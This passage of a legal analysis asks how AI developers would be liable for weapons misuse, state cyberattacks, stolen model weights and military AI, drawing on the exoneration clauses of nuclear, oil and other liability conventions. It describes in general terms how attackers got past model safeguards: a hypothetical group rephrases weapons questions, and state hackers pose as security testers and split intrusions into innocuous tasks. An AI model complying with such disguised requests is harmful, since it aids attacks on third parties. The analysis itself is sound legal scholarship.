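The second requirement goes well beyond the armed-conflict clause in the treaties, because it can be met without an armed conflict. A foreign intelligence service that shut down a country's payment system in peacetime could trigger it. The threshold is high but vague. Simmons & Simmons ask how long the impairment must last, and whether the exclusion still applies if the state restores its security quickly. They describe the new wordings as "largely untested".

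The Lloyd's Market Association, the underwriters' trade body, published four model cyber clauses in late 2021 and replaced them with revised versions in January 2023. Lloyd's itself did not dictate the wording. S&P Global reported in 2023 that many buyers believed the model clauses excluded all state cyber activity, when only one of them did. In *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), Lloyd's sorted the clauses in use into seven types and banned some of them.

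The table applies the first five types to NotPetya. It assumes that a court found Russia responsible, that the attack significantly impaired Ukraine and no other state, and that Merck held a cyber policy with such a clause. The two middle columns concern Merck's computers outside Ukraine.

| Type | State-backed attacks excluded | If NotPetya was not part of a war | If it was part of a war | Permitted in new policies |
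|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | Excluded | Excluded | Yes |
| 2 | Those in a war, and others that significantly impair a state | Excluded | Excluded | Yes |
| 3 | As type 2, except non-war losses outside the impaired state | Covered | Excluded | Yes |
| 4 | As type 3, except war losses outside the warring states | Covered | Covered | No, since January 2025 |
| 5 | As type 2 or 3, but impairment depends on a state responding with force and on broad damage to infrastructure | Probably covered | Excluded | Yes |

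Type 6 consisted of temporary exceptions, which Lloyd's stopped granting. Type 7 consisted of policies with a non-compliant clause or none, which Lloyd's has banned for new insurance since July 2024. In August 2026 the Lloyd's Market Association still listed the 2022 and 2024 bulletins as the rules in force. According to Simmons & Simmons, many cyber policies outside Lloyd's still use wording close to a clause from before the Second World War.

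Under the most common types of exclusion that Lloyd's permits, the insurer of a company like Merck would still want to prove that the attack was part of a war, because that would exclude losses everywhere. Lloyd's has left less room for dispute over wording, but the parties could still dispute whether the attack was part of a war.

The new exclusions can also leave an operator liable for losses its insurance does not cover. If state hackers caused a disaster in peacetime, a convention modelled on the nuclear ones would make the operator liable, but a policy with one of these exclusions might not pay. Nuclear operators are less exposed because they have their own liability policies, but the problem would matter for a new industry insured in the ordinary cyber market.

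### Proving that a state did it

The party trying to avoid payment normally has to prove who carried out the attack. This party is the insurer in a coverage dispute and the operator under most of the conventions. CERCLA requires a defendant to prove its defence on the balance of probabilities. The conventions set no standard of proof, so each national court would apply its own. Many European courts require the judge to be convinced, a standard that is harder to meet with circumstantial evidence from server logs.

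To attribute an attack to a state, investigators first have to link the malware to a group, usually by comparing its code, servers and methods with earlier attacks, and then link the group to that state. The hacking group Handala openly declares its allegiance to a state, but Simmons & Simmons call this declaration a useful indicator, not proof. Even if both links are proven, an operator under a convention would still have to show that the attack was an act of armed conflict, the point on which Merck's insurers lost.

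Governments have the best evidence of who carried out a cyberattack, but much of it is secret and they choose when to publish their conclusions. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. The United States and Britain did so formally in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020. Russia denied involvement and pointed out that the malware had hit Russian companies too. Merck's insurers first raised the war exclusion in March 2018, a month after the formal accusations, although nothing in the court's account shows that the accusations prompted them to do so.

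Allens' *The cyber insurance market reckons with the state malware threat* (2022) explains that, under the first model clauses, the main factor in attributing an attack to another state was whether the affected state's government had done so. If it had not, or took unreasonably long, the insurer had to prove the link from other evidence. For NotPetya, this test would have given different results for computers in Ukraine and the United States, at least at first, because Ukraine had named a culprit and the United States had not.

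The revised clauses of 2023 put less weight on government attribution. The insurer still bears the burden of proof, and the parties consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available, which may include an official statement. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023), each model clause also has a version without an attribution rule. Insurers may use that version only if they show Lloyd's that they have settled attribution in another way, or explain why they need not.

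Politics can affect the outcome under either approach. A government may avoid naming an attacker it is negotiating with, or name one quickly to justify a response. After September 11 the court relied on what the President and Congress had said, so a government that calls a cyberattack an act of war could in effect decide who bears the loss. A court applying a convention would face the same temptation to defer to a government, which might be the operator's own.

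Delay in identifying the attacker hurts an insured company, which needs money at once. Simmons & Simmons suggest that insurers may pay the immediate costs of responding to an attack while reserving the right to refuse the rest. Under a convention, delay instead hurts the operator, which needs a named attacker by trial. Victims benefit from the delay only if the court refuses to postpone the trial while intelligence agencies investigate.

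### Exclusions for AI

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI itself. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for general liability policies. These took effect in January 2026 and remove cover for injury or damage arising out of generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use or development of AI, for its policies covering directors and professional services. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

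These wordings apply whether or not there is a war, and regardless of who caused the harm. Berkley's would apply equally to a chatbot that libels someone and to an AI system that a foreign army turns against a power grid. Insurers mainly worried that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Lloyd's acted on state-backed attacks for a similar reason.

If a state used a developer's model in an attack, both kinds of exclusion could apply. A cyber insurer might refuse to pay because a state was behind the attack, and a general liability insurer because AI was involved. The cyber insurer would have to prove state backing, while the general liability insurer would have to prove only that the harm arose out of AI, which is much easier when the victims' own claim depends on it.

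## Deliberate misuse of AI models by private actors

A group with no ties to any government subscribes to a commercial AI model. The model refuses to help with a biological weapon, but the group rephrases its questions to get past the safeguards. It uses the model's advice over several months to make a pathogen, then releases it in a city. A man whose wife dies in the outbreak sues the developer under a future AI liability convention. No such convention exists, so the only way to judge his chances is to apply the exoneration clauses in existing liability conventions to these facts.

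### How much help models give

The evidence that such an attack is realistic is mixed. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, which the governments at the Bletchley AI summit commissioned. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the experts found that AI systems can write laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments, but were very unsure how much this raises the real risk, because such weapons are hard to make in practice. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* adds that several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

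Later findings suggest a greater danger from skilled attackers. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of abuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that scientists got around the company's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic banned the accounts but was unsure what the scientists wanted. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* notes that legitimate laboratories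 run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. It also describes an alleged plot in India to make the poison ricin, in which the suspects consulted chatbots. It is unclear whether the answers helped them.

The best contrary evidence comes from a laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

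That result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further at almost every intermediate step, and pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. But the trial left out much of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model one small step on a long path to an attack.

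### What the widower must prove first

Under all five patterns, the widower has to show that the model's help was a cause of his wife's death. Statistics like those from the trial would not be enough. If AI makes success 1.4 times as likely, about ten of every fourteen groups that succeed with its help would have succeeded anyway, so in any one case the model probably made no difference. For the same reason, American courts in toxic-chemical cases have often looked for at least a doubling of the risk when a claimant has only statistics.

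The claimant would therefore need evidence about this particular group, such as chat logs showing that it was stuck until the model solved its problem. The developer has those logs, so the convention would have to give the claimant access to them. If the group ran a downloaded model on its own computer, the only logs may be those the police recover.

The logs would also help the developer, because they would show that outsiders were planning to kill people, which third-party clauses require the operator to prove. In proving his own case, the widower would probably prove most of the developer's defence, and the remaining dispute would be about the safeguards.

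### The five patterns

Under the nuclear pattern, the developer must prove that the release was an act of armed conflict and that the harm was directly due to it. It cannot do so if the group has never fought a government, however many people died, so it pays regardless of the quality of its safeguards. The no-exoneration pattern gives the same result more directly, since the developer can dispute only the causal link and the size of the loss.

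Under the terrorism-excluding pattern, the developer must prove that the attack was terrorism to escape liability. It will succeed if the group left a manifesto demanding a change of government, and probably fail if the attacker was a man who hated his former colleagues. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack is a harder case. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas there, apparently in part to disrupt a police raid it expected. Most people call that terrorism, but a court that required a political aim might not. The developer's safeguards do not affect the outcome here either, so a developer that had none could escape liability for an attack by extremists, while a careful competitor paid for the same attack by someone with a private grudge.

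The oil pattern requires the developer to prove that the attackers were third parties, that they intended to cause damage, and that their act "wholly" caused the harm. The last is the hardest to prove. The first should be easy, because a subscriber has a contract with the developer but is not its servant or agent. The reasoning that probably prevents a tanker's own crew from counting as third parties therefore does not apply to customers, though it would apply to an employee of the developer who misused the model. Intent is also easy to prove if the group released the pathogen on purpose. If the pathogen leaked from the group's laboratory too early, the developer would argue that the group made it in order to kill, which is probably enough.

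The precaution pattern replaces that word with a requirement that the attackers succeeded despite safety measures appropriate to the type of activity. The developer must therefore explain what it did and persuade the court that it was enough. It could start from common practice among its competitors. Anthropic's risk report, for example, lists measures against weapons misuse that include real-time filters, later review of conversations, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection of the model weights.

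"Appropriate" safeguards cannot mean unbeatable ones. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, although the best-protected ones took longer to beat.

### Changing one fact at a time

If the developer released the model with no safeguards against weapons questions, the precaution defence fails. The sole-cause defence probably fails too, although the developer can argue that the group was determined enough to beat any safeguard, so the lack of one made no difference. It would have to prove what the group would have done if safeguards had existed.

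A developer with sound safeguards is in a much better position under the precaution pattern. If, for example, outside experts attacked the model for weeks before its release, the developer fixed the weaknesses they found, and the group needed rare skill and several months to get past the safeguards, the developer should escape liability. The precaution condition exists for operators like this one. Under the oil pattern, the developer's position is still uncertain.

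Both defences would probably fail, however, if a tester had reported the group's exact method two months earlier and the developer had done nothing, since safeguards with a known flaw are hard to call appropriate. The developer could reply that it receives thousands of reports and was dealing with the most serious ones first, which might persuade a court if its records support this.

Ramakrishnan worries more generally that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Ignored warnings illustrate this, because a company that never asks testers to look for risks has no warnings to ignore. The burden of proof partly corrects this, since such a company would also have no test results to show that its measures were appropriate.

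Misuse is hardest to control when the developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can then no longer monitor users, close their accounts or withdraw the model. RAND's researchers found that a few open-weight models came close to the frontier in capability and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarises the international report, states that misuse of such models is harder to prevent and trace.

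Under the precaution pattern, a developer could hardly claim that the group succeeded "despite" safeguards that anyone with modest skill can remove. Its best reply is that publishing weights is a separate type of activity, with its own standard for appropriate safeguards. A court that accepted this argument would excuse nearly every publisher that followed the usual practice of other publishers.

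Open weights create another problem under the oil pattern, which exempts the operator from liability for deliberate misuse only if people who intended the damage wholly caused it. The group may have downloaded a copy from which a hobbyist had already removed the safeguards without intending any harm. On a literal reading, the hobbyist's contribution means the exemption does not apply and the developer is liable. This assumes that the treaty treats the publisher of the weights as the operator. Drafters might not do so, and they have a possible precedent in the nuclear conventions, which stop covering a radioactive source once its maker has sold it.

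### Did the attackers "wholly" cause the harm?

The oil pattern's defence can still apply to misuse, even though the widower has had to prove by this stage that the model's help was a cause of the death. If that alone meant the attackers had not "wholly" caused the death, no shipowner could ever use the defence either, because a tanker's oil contributes to every oil spill. The drafters must have meant that only contributions beyond the mere presence of the dangerous thing would defeat the defence. The Swedish judgment on the *Tsesis* supports this reading, since "wholly" there seemed to mean that nobody else was at fault in a way that mattered.

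A model differs from oil in a ship's hold because its developer trained it to refuse such requests, yet it answered them for months. A court could treat that as a separate failure, like a valve that bursts under a pressure it should have withstood. Strict liability normally makes the operator pay for such failures, even when the operator took every reasonable care.

If any safeguard that someone gets past counts as a contribution by the developer, the developer always loses. If only a failure to take care counts, a developer with sound safeguards is exonerated, and the oil pattern becomes almost the same as the precaution pattern. The first reading is somewhat better, because the drafters of the oil convention could have written a test of reasonable care and did not. Every developer that releases a model today also knows that someone may well get past its safeguards, and accepts that risk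 for commercial reasons. Still, a court that thought the developer blameless could reasonably adopt the second reading.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes a compromise for ordinary negligence law, in which only a sophisticated attempt to get past a developer's safeguards would break the chain of causation. The paper argues that it would be unconscionable for a developer to keep weak safeguards and then blame the user who got past them. Sophistication is hard to judge, however. Anthropic reports that a hacking operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because AI now supplies the skill. A novice could perhaps use one model to work out how to defeat another's safeguards. It would be better to ask how long the safeguards withstood expert testers than how clever the attacker was.

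The table gives the likely outcomes if the widower has proved causation and the attackers belonged to no state and no armed conflict.

| Developer's conduct | Nuclear pattern | Oil pattern | Precaution pattern | Terrorism-excluding pattern | No-exoneration pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | Pays | Probably pays | Pays | Excused if the attack was terrorism | Pays |
| Safeguards tested and sound | Pays | Uncertain, probably pays | Excused | Excused if the attack was terrorism | Pays |
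| Warning ignored | Pays | Probably pays | Probably pays | Excused if the attack was terrorism | Pays |
| Weights published | Pays, if it counts as the operator | Probably pays, if it counts as the operator | Depends on what is appropriate for publishers | Excused if the attack was terrorism | Pays, if it counts as the operator |

### Intervening crimes in American law

American negligence law has dealt with the same problem for much longer through the doctrine of superseding cause, a later act that takes over responsibility for the harm and frees the person who was careless earlier. A crime can be a superseding cause but often is not. *Operational Agency* (2026) relies on section 34 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by American scholars and judges, under which a later act is not a superseding cause if it falls within the risk that the first person created.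 If a developer was careless because its model was easy to turn into a weapon, someone turning it into a weapon falls within that risk and so does not free the developer from responsibility.

Other writers give more weight to the attacker's role. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) suggests that a court might treat a person who uses an elaborate jailbreak and connects the model to social media to bully vulnerable users as a superseding cause. *Operational Agency* accepts that a malicious prompt can also be a superseding cause, but adds that the developer may still share liability for a tool that was so easy to exploit.

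The bombers who attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 used a fertiliser-based explosive, which they left in a van in the public garage. The Port Authority, the public body that owned the towers, sued fertiliser manufacturers, arguing that they could have sold a version that was harder to detonate. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1999, partly because the bombers' crime broke the chain of causation.

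Victims meanwhile sued the Port Authority, whose own security staff had warned in 1985 about the risk of a car bomb in that garage. In 2005 a jury put 68 per cent of the fault on the Port Authority and 32 per cent on the bombers. New York's highest court dismissed the case in 2011 because the Port Authority was immune as a public body. It did not hold that the bombers' crime excused the Port Authority's carelessness.

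A developer that runs its own model resembles the owner of the garage, because attackers use its systems and it can monitor them, refuse their requests and exclude them. A developer that has published its weights is closer to the fertiliser company, which had no contact with the bombers and no way to stop them. This comparison is slightly too favourable to the publisher, because a model, unlike fertiliser, can answer questions about how to build the bomb.

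Under American negligence law the widower must prove carelessness, which he would not have to do under a strict-liability convention. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to other people. The oil convention is also better for victims when the shipowner and a deliberate wrongdoer both contributed to the loss, because the shipowner then owes all of it, up to its cap. In some American states, a jury can leave a careless defendant with only its own share.

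### The European rule

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) provides in Article 13 that a manufacturer's liability for a defective product "is not reduced or disallowed" when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals, which explain the directive's provisions, give the example of someone who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The directive treats software as a product, contains no defence for war or terrorism, and forbids caps on what a manufacturer owes.

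If the widower could prove that the model was defective, the attackers' part in his wife's death would therefore not help the developer, but he might struggle to prove it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and courts judge this partly by the product's reasonably foreseeable use. The recitals extend foreseeable use to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as the behaviour of children, and elsewhere describe it as the result of lawful behaviour. The developer would argue that mass murder is neither reasonable misuse nor lawful behaviour, and that a stabbing does not make a kitchen knife defective.

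A claimant can reasonably argue that unlawful misuse does not rule out a defect, because the hacker in the recitals also acts unlawfully, yet the product is still defective if its security was too weak. AI companies also advertise their safeguards, whereas knife makers do not promise that their knives cannot be used to hurt people, and courts must consider how a product is presented. On balance, a model that anyone could persuade to help with a weapon looks defective, while one whose safeguards withstood experts for weeks probably does not.

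That is close to the question under the precaution pattern, but here the widower has to show that the safeguards were inadequate, whereas under the Lugano Convention the operator has to show that they were appropriate. The directive eases his burden of proof by letting courts order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, courts must also presume it unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

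The developer can still plead that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available. This defence might work for an entirely new method of attack, but it is weak against the general charge that someone could get past the safeguards, because everyone in the industry knows that this can happen.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which has the same third-party rule but does not mention software. An earlier model could still come under the new rules if a later update substantially altered it.

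The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. A university that publishes model weights for research would probably be exempt. A company that gives weights away to attract customers probably would not, because the directive covers commercial supply even when it is free of charge. Such a company could argue that its model was safe when published and became defective only when someone removed the safeguards. The widower would reply that the model was already defective because its safeguards were so easy to remove.

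The directive leaves nuclear accidents to the international conventions that member states have ratified. If the EU did the same for an AI convention that had a third-party clause and barred other lawsuits against the developer, the widower could lose his European claim.

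## State attacks, stolen models and military use of AI

If the group that released the pathogen had worked for a government, the developer could have tried another defence. Four of the five patterns contain the armed-conflict clause, which excuses the developer no matter how weak its safeguards were. Because there is no AI convention, existing treaties are again the only guide to when that clause would apply.

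### State hackers with a commercial account

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

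The hackers chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. In one example it worked for one to four hours on a break-in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. To get past the safeguards, the hackers claimed to work for security firms that were testing clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and closed the accounts over the following ten days.

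This campaign was almost certainly not "hostilities". The hackers copied information and, as far as Anthropic reported, destroyed nothing. States spy on one another constantly in peacetime without treating it as war. The victims would probably have no claim anyway, because liability conventions mainly compensate for death, injury, damaged property and environmental harm, and copying a company's designs causes none of these.

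Suppose instead that the group had used its access to one of the chemical manufacturers to open a valve, and the gas had killed people in the next town. The *Tallinn Manual*, an unofficial restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts that such operations alone could start an armed conflict, but records disagreement among its experts about how much damage that would take. Governments have so far answered cyberattacks mostly with indictments and sanctions. If the victims' government did the same here, a court would probably not find that a war had begun, and under the nuclear pattern the developer would pay. If the two countries were already at war, the developer would very likely escape liability.

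The developer has the attackers' account records, so it would be better placed than Merck's insurers were to prove who the attackers were. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Anthropic made its attribution with "high confidence". But the company's published account does not set out the evidence, and in a lawsuit the developer would have a financial interest in showing that its customers were soldiers.

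The developer could instead try to rely on a third-party-act clause. State hackers are third parties who intend damage, so the oil pattern leads to the same argument over "wholly" as private misuse does, and the developer probably pays. Under the precaution pattern, the court would have to decide whether the developer should have verified a customer's claim to be a security tester. The terrorism-excluding pattern gives the strangest result. A covert state attack in peacetime is not war and, on many definitions, not terrorism either, so the developer pays, although it would have escaped liability if extremists had opened the same valve.

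### Stolen weights

A state that steals a model's weights can run the model on its own computers without an account or a cover story. It can also remove the safeguards and use the model for years with nobody monitoring it.

An AI convention that copied the nuclear rule on stolen material would make developers liable for harm done with stolen models. This would be much harsher on developers than the nuclear rule is on operators. Stolen fuel is missing from the store, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out. The thief can also make any number of copies and train them further.

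The victims might never learn which developer to sue unless someone seized the attackers' computers. Investigators can often trace nuclear material to its source by its composition, but a pathogen carries no mark of the AI model that helped design it.

Public authorities designate the operators under the Paris Convention, so a state that stole a model's weights, unlike an ordinary thief, could designate its own laboratory as the operator. If the state belonged to the treaty and did so, the laboratory would arguably have taken charge of the weights, and the original developer would be free of liability. A government that stole in secret would be unlikely to reveal the theft by designating the laboratory, so in practice the developer would remain the only operator the victims could sue.

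Even a strict rule on stolen weights would not make the developer liable for a state's use of them in war. If an army used the stolen model to bring down an enemy's power grid, the damage would be directly due to an act of armed conflict, and the developer would owe nothing under any pattern that exonerates it for such damage. If an official sold a copy to criminals who did the same thing in peacetime, the developer would be liable under the nuclear pattern, though its security could have been equally bad in both cases.

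#### How well developers can protect weights

Under the oil and precaution patterns, the quality of that security matters. The usual yardstick is a 2024 report on securing model weights by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the think tank RAND. Its five security levels range from protection against amateurs to protection against the most capable states. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the top level into requirements, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions".

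Leading developers are well short of that. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), relaying a December 2026 *Financial Times* report, states that security assessments placed both companies at or below level 3. That is probably enough against criminals but not against skilled hackers working for a government. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. The general picture does not depend on those ratings, because Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the level required.

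In a lawsuit under the oil pattern, the victims would quote that admission to show that the thieves had not "wholly" caused the harm. The developer would answer that a determined state would have got in anyway, and would have to prove it. The meaning of "wholly" is as uncertain here as in cases of private misuse, but the victims have the stronger argument because the developer knew its defences were inadequate against this attacker.

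Under the precaution pattern, the developer would argue that its measures were appropriate because nobody in the industry had better ones, but courts do not always accept that argument. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tug owners supplied them at the time. The judge wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting new devices.

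Better protection for weights also seems to be available. The *Financial Times* quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. She said they would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their supply chains and restrict employees' access, and that this could slow their work. A company that chooses to forgo those measures for the sake of speed weakens its claim to have taken appropriate care.

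The developer's best counter-argument is that protecting companies from foreign states is the government's job. The court in *Siegel* reasoned similarly when it refused to make a power company prepare for enemy attack. Rosen herself thinks developers need classified threat assessments and specialist help that only the government can provide. But the comparison with *Siegel* is imperfect, because a company can disconnect a server itself but can't defend against bombers. On balance, the precaution defence should fail for a developer that has publicly warned of what its model could do in the wrong hands but has not secured it against the thieves it fears most.

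#### Copying a model without stealing it

Distillation may let a state get much of a model's ability without access to its weights. It involves asking the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that three American agencies accuse Chinese AI companies of doing this to leading US models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts the number of companies at six and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the models they copied.

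A rule on stolen weights would probably not apply to a model trained to copy another, since the copy has its own weights and its own developer. If that developer's country had joined the convention, victims could sue the developer there. If not, they would have to argue that the original developer caused harm done with a model it did not build, and most courts would probably reject that argument.

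### Attacks on data centres and on AI that runs infrastructure

Armies have already attacked data centres that run AI. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company as large as AWS. Banks, payment firms and the ride-sharing app Careem had outages.

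Amazon groups its data centres into zones so that one can fail without taking down the region, but the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. The sites had guards, fences and cameras, but these were meant to stop intruders, not missiles, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the data centres were still offline in mid-September. Some customers lost their data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

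These were ordinary cloud failures, which an AI convention might not have covered. The convention would matter if, for example, an electricity company balanced its grid with an AI system on those servers. If the strike stopped the system, causing the grid to collapse and hospital patients to die, the developer would have a clear war defence. The defence should succeed even if the fire sprinklers did more damage than the drones, because only the ordinary consequences of an explosion came between the strike and the failure.

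The defence is weaker if the AI system restarts a week later from an old backup, misjudges demand and overloads a line. Under the "directly due" wording of the nuclear treaties, the victims could argue that the developer's recovery procedure was the direct cause. The oil convention's "resulted from" wording favours the developer more.

The war defence applies even if the developer chose an unwise place for its servers. After the March strikes, Amazon advised customers to move to other regions. A developer that ignored the advice and lost its system in a second attack would still escape liability, since that attack too would be an act of war. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the site in Bahrain because Amazon hosts work for the US military there, and Amazon declined to comment. Companies that accept such work may make their sites more attractive targets, and everyone else who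 relies on the same building shares the risk. This weakens the argument that a company has nothing to do with the wars that affect it, but the clause contains no exception for such cases.

An attacker could also deceive the AI system instead of attacking the building that houses it, for example by feeding it false readings from the grid. In December 2015 hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in western Ukraine by taking over the controls of three electricity companies, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers over the attack. Because Ukraine and Russian-backed forces were already fighting in the east, a court could plausibly call the attack an act of armed conflict. It probably could not if the same officers blacked out a country at peace with Russia, and the developer would then pay under the nuclear pattern. The developer would probably pay under the oil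 pattern too if a competent engineer would have questioned the false readings, because the system's failure to detect them would have contributed to the blackout.

### When the government is the user

The hackers and thieves in these cases use AI that the developer never meant them to have. But developers deliberately supply some systems to armed forces, and states may exclude those systems from an AI convention altogether.

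Older liability treaties have similar exclusions. The oil convention does not apply to warships, and the 1997 Vienna text does not apply to nuclear installations used for non-peaceful purposes. The first AI laws also contain such exclusions. Article 3 of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) excludes national defence from the treaty's scope. It also lets each state exempt activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these respect international law and the state's democratic institutions. The European Commission (2025) traces the defence exclusion to the Council's founding statute, which keeps the Council out of defence matters. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), the national-security exemption applies to any type of entity, so a private contractor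 can benefit from it as much as a ministry.

*Article 2* of the EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, similarly leaves out systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the activity. The Act's preamble extends this to a system sold for civilian purposes that an army then uses, according to the text on the consultancy DATUREX's website. The Act can therefore cover a model when a hospital uses it but not when an air force does. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* criticises the Act for paying too little attention to how hard it is to separate national security from ordinary public security.

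Neither of these laws specifies who compensates victims, but the governments that negotiated them would probably want the same exclusion in a liability treaty. Under that exclusion, victims of a military system could in theory sue the developer under ordinary law. But in the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1988 that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier warned of the dangers it knew about. In that case, a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned because he could not open the escape hatch. A developer that built an AI targeting system to the Pentagon's specifications would use the same defence. State immunity would protect most governments from suits in foreign courts.

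#### If the convention covered military systems

Without a scope exclusion, the armed-conflict clause would decide most cases. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* was chasing Iranian gunboats when its Aegis combat system labelled an approaching airliner as a fighter jet. The crew had data suggesting the aircraft was no threat, but they authorised the system to fire and killed all 290 people on board. If an AI convention with this clause had applied, the system's maker would have argued that the deaths were directly due to an act of hostilities, and would very probably have won.

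A harder case is an AI tool that mistakes an exercise for an attack and leads a government to launch missiles at a country it was at peace with. The launch is an act of armed conflict, but the tool's earlier mistake caused it. The outcome may depend on whether the defence applies according to the cause of the incident, as in the Paris Convention, or the cause of the damage, as in the 1997 Vienna text. If the incident is the false alarm, it happened in peacetime and the defence fails under the Paris wording. Under the Vienna wording, the missiles did the damage, so the developer would escape liability for a war that its own system had started. The oil convention also refers to the cause of the damage and would probably lead to the same result.

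The table gives the likely outcome for the developer in each case, assuming that the victims can prove causation and that the convention covers the system.

| Case | Nuclear pattern | Oil pattern | Precaution pattern | Terrorism-excluding pattern | No-exoneration pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State hackers with an account kill people in peacetime | Probably pays | Probably pays | Depends on safeguards | Probably pays | Pays |
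| State uses stolen weights to kill people in peacetime | Probably pays | Probably pays | Probably pays | Probably pays | Pays |
| Either attack during a war between the two states | Excused | Excused | Excused | Excused | Pays |
| Missile strike stops an AI system that runs a grid | Excused | Excused | Excused | Excused | Pays |
| Army's own system kills civilians in battle | Excused | Excused | Excused | Excused | Pays |
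| Army's own system starts a war by mistake | Depends on wording | Probably excused | Depends on wording | Depends on wording | Pays |

### War torts

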